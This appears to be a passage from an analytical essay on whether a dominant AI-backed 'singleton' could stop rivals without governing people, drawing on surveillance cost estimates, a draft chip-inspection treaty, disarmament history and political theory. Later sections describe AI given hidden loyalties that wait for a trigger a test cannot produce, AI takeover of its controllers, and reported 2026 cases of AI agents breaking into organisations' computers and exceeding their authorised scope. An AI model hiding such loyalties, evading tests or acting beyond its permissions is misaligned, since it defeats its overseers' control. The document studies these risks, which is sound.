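In general, the smaller and more ordinary the things a rival needs, the closer preventing rivals comes to governing people. This is partly because there are more places to search. The world has something like 10,000 data centres and 2 billion homes. If a detection method wrongly flags one place in 10,000 each year, inspectors will visit about one innocent data centre, but 200,000 innocent homes. To inspect homes, they would need powers of entry, records of who lives where, and some way to settle disputes with people they had wrongly accused, so they would already be enforcing laws on individuals.

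New technology can make a danger easier or harder to police. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs a smaller plant or less energy makes a bomb project easier to hide. To make biology easier to police, he suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for laboratories, which can now buy their own machines to do it. That would create a chokepoint, but only while such machines remained hard to build at home.

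### What it would cost to watch everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. Software interprets the recording as it arrives. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the video and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors.

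He calculates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output at $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, and he doesn't estimate what the system would cost now. Staffing alone could be expensive. If the software referred one minute of each person's week to an officer, 8 billion people would generate 133 million hours of video a week, enough to occupy 3.3 million officers full-time.

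AI could replace the officers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined a loyal AI watching each person. They start their cost estimate with eight A100s, older Nvidia chips that together rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 and probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching one person day and night would cost $87,600 a year, roughly six times the world's average income today. Watching everyone would take the equivalent of about 20 billion H100s, over 4,000 times the computing power China had access to in 2026.

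Nobody could pay for this now. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an economy with AGI could, but that depends on the price of computing relative to income.

| Fall in the price of computing, relative to income | Cost of a full-time AI watcher for everyone, as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | About 600% |
| 10-fold | About 60% |
| 100-fold | About 6% |
| 1,000-fold | About 0.6% |

If output doubled every year while the population and the price of computing stayed the same, the thousandfold change would take ten years. A singleton could also combine the two designs, using simple software for most of the watching and having it call on a human-level AI for one minute in every thousand. The human-level AI would then cost only $88 per person per year, even at 2022 prices.

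AI workers may be harder to watch than people, however. If the societies under the singleton ran their own AI workers, each worker might need a watcher too. If each watcher used as much computing power as a worker, surveillance would double the computing power needed for AI labour. A society can also add AI workers much faster than it can add people.

Finnveden and colleagues think stability would take much less than a watcher for every person, perhaps only enough surveillance to enforce their three prohibitions. How much that is depends on how small a dangerous project can be. If one person could build a weapon able to destroy the institution, enforcing the ban on such weapons might require watching everyone.

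Waiting until such a weapon appeared before watching people might leave a singleton too little time. Bostrom points out that the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while building a surveillance system would take years. He suggests that a society could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, perhaps requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". A singleton with such a system could start governing everyone almost at once, even if it might not govern people on most days.

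### A draft agreement for policing AI

The most relevant detailed plan for policing a technology worldwide comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence until it was safe. It covers inspection in much more detail than an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A singleton would presumably exempt itself, but it could use the same methods on everyone else.

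The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would track chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into these facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their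 destruction, so a government couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They might install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They might also require slow cables between chips, since training a large model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running one. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

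So far this is mostly surveillance of machines, and private owners could keep their chips. The hard part is finding small clusters. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements with how long each cluster would take to reach the banned level, using their optimistic assumption about chip speed. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling.

| Cluster, in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard it is to find |
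|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a small supermarket, and it could break the limit in four months. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, and the same cluster would need 32 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Small hidden clusters become a serious threat mainly if methods improve.

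A government could look for chips by requiring owners to report them, examining sales records, interviewing technicians who build data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not give enough assurance if a government sabotages the search on its own territory, and they would rely on foreign intelligence and special inspections to fill the gap. Smuggling shows how large that gap could be. Epoch AI's median estimate is that roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If only one in a hundred of these stayed off the register, a secret project would have the equivalent of 6,600 H100s. The critics who doubted that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough to deter it by sabotage have an even stronger case here, because a secret project would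 be designed to escape notice.

Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that the plan is too lenient. The plan lets countries keep their chips, so a country that left the agreement could start training immediately. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others far more time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose inspection anyway, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A singleton that cared only about supremacy might choose destruction, and would then have fewer machines to inspect.

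### From watching machines to watching researchers

Counting chips would become less useful every year as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold each year, the coalition would have to lower its 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

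Their solution is to stop research that improves the algorithms. The agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites. If the coalition prohibited a type of research outright, funding, teaching and publishing it would also be prohibited. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it.

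To enforce the ban, the coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Watching 50,000 specialists is a much smaller task than watching 8 billion people, and it could postpone the need to search homes. But the monitoring would extend to universities, journals and private conversations, and the list of specialists would grow if people could teach themselves from old papers.

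AI systems that can do research make inspection harder still, because an existing model can look for better algorithms without a new training run. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking the model to do, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to verify than whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up such research substantially. That assumption is weaker now, and a singleton that had to last for centuries could not safely rely on it.

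The agreement could also fail after its inspectors had done their job. Its first executive council would consist of the United States and China. The council approves special inspections and acts only by consensus, so under the draft either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Even if both agreed that somebody had cheated, they would still have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force.

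### Three attempts to keep a country disarmed

Attempts to disarm Germany after each world war, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, succeeded or failed in different ways. They show that detecting a violation and stopping it are separate problems. If enforcers detect 95 per cent of violations but act on only half of those, they stop fewer than half of all violations, and better surveillance would hardly help.

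| | Germany after 1919 | Germany after 1945 | Iraq, 1991 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed | Germany's own governments | At first, the four occupying powers | Saddam Hussein |
| Main limits | 100,000 soldiers; no tanks, submarines or military aircraft | No armed forces; limits on heavy industry and research | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; no missiles with a range above 150 kilometres |
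| Inspection or occupation | Inspection, 1920 to 1927 | Occupation, until 1955 in the West | Inspection, 1991 to 1998 and 2002 to 2003 |
| Why it ended | The Allies wanted reconciliation | Each side in the Cold War wanted German soldiers | The United States and its allies invaded |

After the First World War, the Allies sent several hundred officers to Germany to supervise the destruction of its surplus weapons. They destroyed tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, although German officials hid equipment and obstructed visits. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, inspections largely stopped for over a year. A general inspection that began in 1924 found so many violations that the Allies postponed their departure from Cologne, which was due in January 1925. Up to this point, the Allies were both detecting violations and acting on them.

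The inspectors had no access to what the German army did abroad. From the mid-1920s it trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and later tank crews near Kazan. A German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines for foreign navies, which kept German engineers in practice. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, condemned those dealings in the German parliament. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927. Germany had by then accepted its western borders and joined the League of Nations, and Britain in particular wanted to end the dispute.

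The largest violations were public. In March 1935 Hitler revealed that Germany had an air force, then announced conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's, submarines included. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, where the peace treaty had banned them, and France didn't use force to remove them.

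The Treaty of Versailles' military limits delayed Germany's rearmament. When Hitler took power in 1933, the army still had only about 100,000 men and very few modern weapons. But Germany had kept its factories, its trained officers and much of its technical knowledge, and it invaded Poland six years later. Inspectors who count weapons can miss how quickly a country could make more.

After 1945 the Allies took over the German state. They dismissed officials, ran courts, licensed newspapers and dissolved the armed forces. In 1946 they capped steel production at 5.8 million tonnes a year and banned applied research in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion. These rules controlled inputs and research, but the people enforcing them also governed the country.

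Even so, they didn't control everything. From 1949 about 2,000 former officers organised a secret force in West Germany and planned to mobilise up to 40,000 men if the Soviet Union invaded. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, learned of it in 1951, and the public only in 2014. Its members had few weapons and didn't want to fight the Western Allies, so they were no threat to them. But the force shows that thousands of people could organise in secret in an occupied country.

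The Western Allies chose to end Germany's disarmament because, after war broke out in Korea in 1950, they wanted German help to defend Western Europe. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and built a large army, while promising not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Soviet Union armed East Germany. The Allies kept Germany disarmed for only about a decade, but it has not become their military rival since. Foreign troops, alliance, prosperity and fear of the Soviet Union all made that outcome more likely, and nobody can tell how much the years of occupation contributed.

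Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but failed to detect a programme to enrich uranium at other sites. After the war, the United Nations gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site as guards fired warning shots. They took longer to uncover the biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted making biological agents in 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. It admitted putting the agents in weapons only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors had the main plant demolished in 1996.

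Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for nearly four years. When they returned in November 2002, they found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators then concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

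The limits on Iraq's most dangerous weapons had therefore worked for 12 years, even while inspectors were away. The invaders acted on a danger that didn't exist. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. A singleton that must not lose even once would face the same temptation to treat every gap in the records as a hidden weapon. It could attack innocent societies, or watch all societies closely enough to leave fewer gaps.

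The sanctions on Iraq also show how controlling inputs can turn into administration. The United Nations had cut off most of Iraq's trade, and ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the money went into a UN account, and UN officials reviewed the contracts. In the Kurdish north, UN agencies ran the relief programme themselves. Saddam stayed in power, but for more than six years foreign officials helped decide what his country could buy.

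## Does a singleton need the cooperation of people it does not govern?

Guards, inspectors and customs officers can refuse to do their jobs, and the people they deal with can refuse to help them. A singleton that controlled only a few resources would employ far fewer people than a world government, but it would still need people to run chip factories, search outgoing cargo and defend launch sites. If those people came from societies that the singleton did not govern, they might be loyal to those societies instead.

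### What rulers get from other people

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, argued that rulers have no power of their own. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he traces their power to six sources: belief in their right to rule, the number of people who help them, those people's skills, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires police willing to inflict it and works only on people who fear it.

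In a coup in Germany in March 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, though no army had defeated his troops.

Sharp adds that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more help the ruler needs. This favours a limited singleton, because an agency that runs no schools and collects no income tax can't be harmed by a strike of its teachers or tax inspectors.

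But Sharp also thinks that people can resist effectively only if they have independent organisations, such as churches, unions, cities and provincial governments. Rulers can deal with isolated individuals one at a time. A singleton that left societies to run themselves would leave all these organisations in place, along with national governments and their treasuries. It would need less help than a world government, but the people whose help it did need would be much better able to refuse.

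The social scientist Brian Martin thought Sharp's picture of rulers and subjects left out too much. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), he points out that workers differ in pay, status and ethnicity, that a regime can win some of them over with favours, and that many people benefit from the system that oppresses them. Technology also affects people's ability to resist. A community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer than one that relies on distant suppliers.

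Martin's point about technology matters a great deal for a singleton that controls inputs. Such a singleton might need a society's engineers, but the society might need the singleton's chips, fuel or medicines much more urgently. If both sides stopped cooperating, the side with larger stocks and more substitutes would probably win.

### Violence and power

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reached a conclusion similar to Sharp's by distinguishing power from violence, which people often conflate. She defines power as a group's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does, whereas violence depends on tools. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she argues that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Slaves outnumbered their masters, for instance, but the masters stayed in control because they were organised and supported one another.

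Governments are nearly always better armed than rebels. Arendt says in *On Violence* (1969) that this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. A government may also lose its support long before anyone notices, because very weak regimes can survive for years if nobody tests them. A long period of calm is therefore poor evidence that a singleton could still enforce its prohibitions.

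Arendt's best-known claim on the subject is that violence can destroy power but can't create it. She did not think nonviolent resistance always wins, however, and she thought Gandhi's would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

This distinction partly supports the case for a limited singleton. The singleton would need many members of a society to act with it in order to govern that society, but it might only need to destroy what they built to stop the society from becoming a rival. It would still need power in Arendt's sense within its own ranks, because its soldiers would have to keep obeying it.

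### Would people accept a permanent inferior?

Even if a singleton could keep its own soldiers loyal, the societies beneath it might never accept their position. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that no world order can last if it denies its members recognition. He defines recognition as the legal status of an independent person or group whose rights everyone must respect. This does not include admiration, which no state can guarantee.

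Wendt considers a state that conquers the world and doesn't recognise its victims. Some might accept its rule for a time, but he expects them to try to break away eventually. One reason is that holding people down by force is expensive. The other comes from the philosopher Hegel, who thought that a master can't get satisfying recognition from a slave, since he doesn't value the slave's opinion. Wendt concludes that a world state would be stable only if it recognised all its members as equals.

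A singleton that let societies govern themselves would give them some of this. But they could never arm themselves, build advanced AI or settle space as the singleton did, and they would know it. The singleton could grant them legal rights against itself, but somebody would then have to hear their complaints and enforce the judgements, which would make the singleton more like a government.

Wendt admits that very unequal orders have survived for long periods. People often value their safety more than recognition, may not believe they deserve recognition, and find it hard to organise a revolt. Since he doesn't specify how long the "long run" is, almost no surviving order could be evidence against his claim. His argument also explains why people would try to break away more clearly than why they would succeed. An AI that did not want anyone's respect would not share the master's dissatisfaction,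 so the only problem left would be the effort and resources needed to hold people down.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

From 1603 to 1867, shoguns of the Tokugawa family ruled Japan in the emperor's name while nearly 300 regional lords ran most of the country. Each lord had his own laws, taxes, officials and soldiers. The shoguns and their direct retainers held land that produced about a quarter of Japan's rice.

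The shoguns also kept much of what a rival would need. They owned the most important gold and silver mines, minted the coins, and directly governed Edo (now Tokyo), Osaka, Kyoto and the port of Nagasaki. Dutch and Chinese merchants could trade only at Nagasaki, although a few domains handled other foreign trade. Guards at checkpoints on the five main highways out of Edo looked especially for guns being brought toward the city and women leaving it.

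Checkpoint guards looked for women leaving Edo because the lords' wives were hostages there. Under rules that became compulsory for most lords between 1635 and 1642, a lord generally spent every other year in Edo, and his wife and heir had to live there permanently, so the shogun could punish them if he rebelled. The lord also had to maintain grand houses in Edo and travel back and forth with a large retinue. By some estimates, the houses and travel took 70 to 80 per cent of his yearly spending, and by 1700 nearly every lord was in debt.

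A code issued in 1615 banned lords from building new castles and required the shogun's permission to repair old ones or to arrange a marriage between lordly families. The shogunate couldn't enforce all its rules directly, so it also appealed to the lords' sense of honour, which Sharp would call authority.

For more than two centuries after 1615, no lord went to war with the shogunate. The system began to fail after the American fleet arrived in 1853. The shogunate signed unpopular treaties with foreign powers, and in 1862 it gave up its hostages and its main drain on the lords' money by letting the lords' families go home and cutting the time that lords had to spend in Edo. It did this so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence.

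Satsuma and Choshu, the two domains that did most to overthrow the Tokugawa shogunate, had both been on the losing side when the Tokugawa won control of Japan in 1600. Their return to strength is an example of resurgence, in which a defeated or subordinate society becomes a rival again. Both had repaired their finances in the decades before 1853. Satsuma did so by selling sugar and forcing its creditors to accept repayment over 250 years.

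In 1865 the shogunate was trying to keep modern weapons from Choshu, a domain that had defied it. Another domain, Satsuma, bought about 7,000 rifles in its own name from Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, and passed them on to Choshu. The weapons came through Nagasaki's port, which the shogunate itself controlled. Early the next year the two domains made a secret alliance.

When the shogunate attacked Choshu in the summer of 1866, it depended on troops from other domains. Satsuma refused to send any, and several domains that did take part fought half-heartedly. Choshu won against a much larger force. The last shogun formally returned power to the emperor in November 1867, but in January 1868 his army of about 15,000 fought about 5,000 men from Satsuma and Choshu near Kyoto. As his troops retreated, one allied domain shut its castle gates against them and another opened fire.

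This fits Sharp and Arendt well, since the shogunate lost largely because people it didn't govern stopped helping it. But the same arrangement had lasted about two and a half centuries, so depending on others need not bring a ruler down quickly. A singleton would also have an important advantage over the Tokugawa, whose subjects were alarmed by an American fleet and bought rifles from a Scottish merchant. A singleton would face no such outside interference unless a rival already existed beyond its reach.

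The shoguns had governed millions of people on their own land, but the men who overthrew them extended direct rule to the whole country. They had just used two self-governing domains to take power, and in 1871 they abolished the domains, which left no one else the chance to do the same. They sent out governors, and within two years they had introduced conscription and a national land tax.

### When the gate is the prize

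The historian Frederick Cooper describes much weaker gatekeepers in *Africa Since 1940* (2002). Colonial governments in Africa had limited control over life in the villages, but they controlled the points where each colony met the world economy. They taxed goods at the ports, licensed traders, and decided who could travel or obtain foreign currency. The leaders who took over at independence inherited the same position. Cooper calls the result a gatekeeper state, which has little control over the society within its borders, or in Mann's terms, little infrastructural power.

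In Ghana, for example, a government board bought the cocoa crop at a fixed price, sold it abroad and kept any profit. Whoever ran the government controlled most of the country's export income. When the board paid too little, farmers smuggled cocoa into neighbouring countries. Soldiers and police overthrew the first president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, and four more coups succeeded by the end of 1981.

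A gate is a tempting target because a small group can capture it and live off the income without winning over the rest of the country. If a port and its export licences bring in $500 million a year, and 500 soldiers can seize the capital, each could gain up to a million dollars a year. A government that relied on income tax would be harder to exploit, since the plotters would still need thousands of officials and millions of taxpayers to cooperate.

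Cooper also points out that a colonial governor who lost control could ask for troops from Europe. The African presidents who came after usually had only their own armies, whose officers were best placed to remove them. Presidents tried to protect themselves by giving jobs and licences to supporters and by preventing anyone else from becoming independently rich, but this made it even worse to be excluded, which gave the excluded more reason to seize the gate.

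The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted more than 200 attempted coups in Africa since 1950, about half of them successful. Gates don't explain all of these coups. Senegal, Tanzania and Botswana also inherited colonial gates, and none has had a successful coup. Parties with broad support, leaders who shared out income more widely, and small or carefully managed armies probably made a difference.

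Anyone who seized a singleton's chip factories and launch sites would gain far more than a country's cocoa income. The singleton would need guards who could defeat any rival and who would never want to seize these facilities for themselves.

### If machines do the work

Arendt allowed one exception to her rule that violence depends on power. She thought robot soldiers might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022), Roger Berkowitz, who directs a centre devoted to her work, connects this passage with AI and armed drones, which he thinks would greatly help regimes that rely on violence.

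Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop the same idea in the Forethought report that much of the argument for a limited singleton is based on. They divide successful rebellions into two kinds. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as its soldiers, carry out the coup or let it happen. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters oppose them. If loyal AI replaced the supporters, the first kind would disappear. The second would require rebels strong enough to beat the regime's machines, which isn't plausible if the regime is far ahead.

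Loyal AI could replace some of Sharp's six sources much more easily than others.

| Source of a ruler's power | Could loyal AI replace it? |
|---|---|
| Belief in the ruler's right to rule | The machines don't need it, but without it more people would resist |
| People who help | Yes |
| Skills and knowledge | Yes, if AI can do every essential job |
| Habits of obedience | Largely, since the ruler needs less obedience |
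| Material resources | Only if the ruler already holds the mines, land and factories |
| Ability to punish | Yes, though threats still fail against people who don't fear them |

Sharp argues that disobedience hurts rulers in proportion to how much they depend on the people who disobey. By that reasoning, it would not harm the fully automated institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine.

The French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 shows on a small scale how an occupier can replace people who refuse to cooperate. The occupiers wanted German coal, and German miners and railway workers refused to supply it. At first France and Belgium got less coal than before they invaded, but deliveries recovered after they brought in thousands of their own railway workers and engineers. The German government paid the strikers largely by printing money, which helped to destroy its currency,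 and it ended the resistance in September. The replacement workers had greatly weakened the strike, though the occupation remained expensive and unpopular.

A singleton that automated almost every job could still be vulnerable. If robots mined the ore, drove the trucks and guarded the factory, but only 200 human technicians could repair the machines that print the chips, those technicians could stop everything by refusing to work. Automation would have left fewer people whose cooperation mattered and given each of them more leverage. Finnveden and colleagues' argument applies in full only once AI can also do the last few essential jobs.

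Refusal could also hurt a singleton that relied on others for information. The inspection schemes in the previous section depend partly on governments that register their chips and on citizens who report violations. If everyone stopped reporting, the singleton would know much less about possible rivals. It could threaten to cut off chips or fuel to any society that didn't report honestly. Otherwise it would have to send its own inspectors and perhaps install its own sensors, which local people might keep breaking.

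### Who controls the loyal machines?

People who want to seize power have usually needed many others to help them or stand aside. If AI can replace those others, a few people, or even one, might be enough. Machines that never question an order also protect whoever can give the orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this problem in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought.

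Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly build a military whose AI obeys him personally. Someone with access to an AI's training might give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it was time to act. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Or a small group might have sole use of AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

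All these dangers would be greatest at a singleton's chokepoints. An engineer who could change the instructions of the machines guarding the chip factories might take control of the singleton without defeating its army. A society that could never match that army might find it much easier to bribe the engineer.

One protection is to require several people to approve any important order. Suppose seven people each have a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can command the machines, the chance that a corrupt person can command them is about 30 per cent. If four must agree, the chance that enough of them are corrupt falls to about one in 5,000. But conspirators recruit one another, so the real chance would be higher. The rule could also leave the singleton unable to act in an emergency if three honest people can't be reached and a fourth refuses.

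The report also recommends that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, whoever orders it. This would restore, in machines, the ability to refuse that Sharp thought was the main limit on rulers. A singleton that adopted the rule would be safer from its own officers, but its machines would need a reliable way to tell an illegal seizure of power from a lawful change of leadership. The two sides in a coup often disagree about which of these is happening.

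### Rivals inside the coalition

The Tokugawa came to power by breaking up a ruling coalition. In 1598 the dying ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi appointed five great lords, including Tokugawa Ieyasu, to govern until his young son grew up. Ieyasu defeated his main opponents within two years and eliminated the son in 1615.

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss a modern version of this problem in their Forethought note on world government. If a private company built the first AGI, its chief executive might outwit the board, conspire with it, or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. They prefer a project run by several democratic governments, partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

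Such a coalition would have to decide how to divide votes among its members. Dividing them by population would be dangerous if a country could create digital citizens. Two members with 50 million people each would start with equal votes, but if one doubled its population in a month, it would have two thirds of the votes. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore suggest fixed shares, though they concede that these could become very unfair as populations changed. They also want the first arrangement to expire after a set number of years, so that members can negotiate a better one. That negotiation would give every member a reason to strengthen its position beforehand.

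The coalition also has to decide whether its members share one AI workforce or each keep their own. A faction that gains control of a shared workforce controls everything. Separate workforces make a takeover harder, but the members could fight one another, and the coalition might stop being a single agency.

Countries outside the coalition might still attack it before its lead was secure. To make this less likely, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Even a project that planned to automate everything would therefore need some outside cooperation until its lead was secure.

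### Can the machines stay loyal?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider loyalty the less certain part of their case. They know of no convincing reason why AI couldn't keep the same goals indefinitely, but they can't show that they have found every way its goals might change. They suggest testing AI systems in simulated crises, resetting them often to a version that has passed the tests, and having several copies vote on important decisions.

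Voting helps a great deal if the copies fail independently. If each makes a disloyal decision 1 per cent of the time, the majority of three does so about 0.03 per cent of the time. But copies of one model probably share many faults. If a tenth of the failures affected every copy at once, the majority would still make disloyal decisions at least 0.1 per cent of the time, however many copies voted.

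Tests can also miss a disloyal AI if it waits for a signal that the testers can't produce. The signal might be the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to recognise but practically impossible to find. The three writers propose supervising an AI more closely whenever it meets something that no test covered, and using tools that let supervisors read its intentions directly. They think an institution willing to pay for such tools would more likely than not get ones that are good enough.

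Current systems fall far short of that standard. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security evaluations. OpenAI also reportedly shelved a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on AI to respect the limits they set, though they don't show that it will try to overthrow its owners.

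Relying on AI soldiers also removes one of the best defences against disloyal AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, since they couldn't easily use people to control it. A singleton that had dismissed its human soldiers would be in the same position. If its AI then took over, the people who had set up the singleton would lose control. The singleton might survive under the AI's command, and the societies beneath it might not notice much difference at first.

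### Governing the people who govern

Most conquerors have tried to rule through local people. Arendt notes that an invader quickly looks for a "native power base", as Germany did in occupied Norway, where Vidkun Quisling led a government that served the Germans. After Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Moscow needed eight months to get a dependable leader, Gustáv Husák, into office. He and his party then controlled the country for two decades, with a Soviet garrison in reserve.

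A singleton with loyal machines might not need help from people it does not govern, but it could find that help convenient. It would be easier for the singleton to make a president responsible for closing every illegal laboratory in her country than to search for the laboratories itself, but it would then care a great deal about who was president.

If a singleton chose a society's officials, or could veto any candidate, it would be at least partly governing that society, because choosing officials is part of governing. By this standard, the Tokugawa shoguns governed the lords of Japan. They decided where the lords lived and whom they could marry, and could confiscate a domain if its lord died without an approved heir. They left the lords to govern most of the country's roughly 30 million people. A singleton could likewise avoid an enormous amount of administration by controlling a few hundred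 leaders, but it would then control more than resources.

If a singleton banned private chip factories but accepted whoever won an election, it would restrict one kind of conduct, whoever held office, and leave voters to choose their officials. It could still influence that choice without appointing or vetoing anyone. During the Cold War, Finland had free elections, its own courts and a market economy. In October 1961, a few months before a presidential election, the Soviet Union demanded military consultations. The main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen, who had good relations with Moscow, withdrew from the race, and Kekkonen stayed in office for another two decades. Voters in a society that depended on a singleton's chips might be just as careful about whom they elected.
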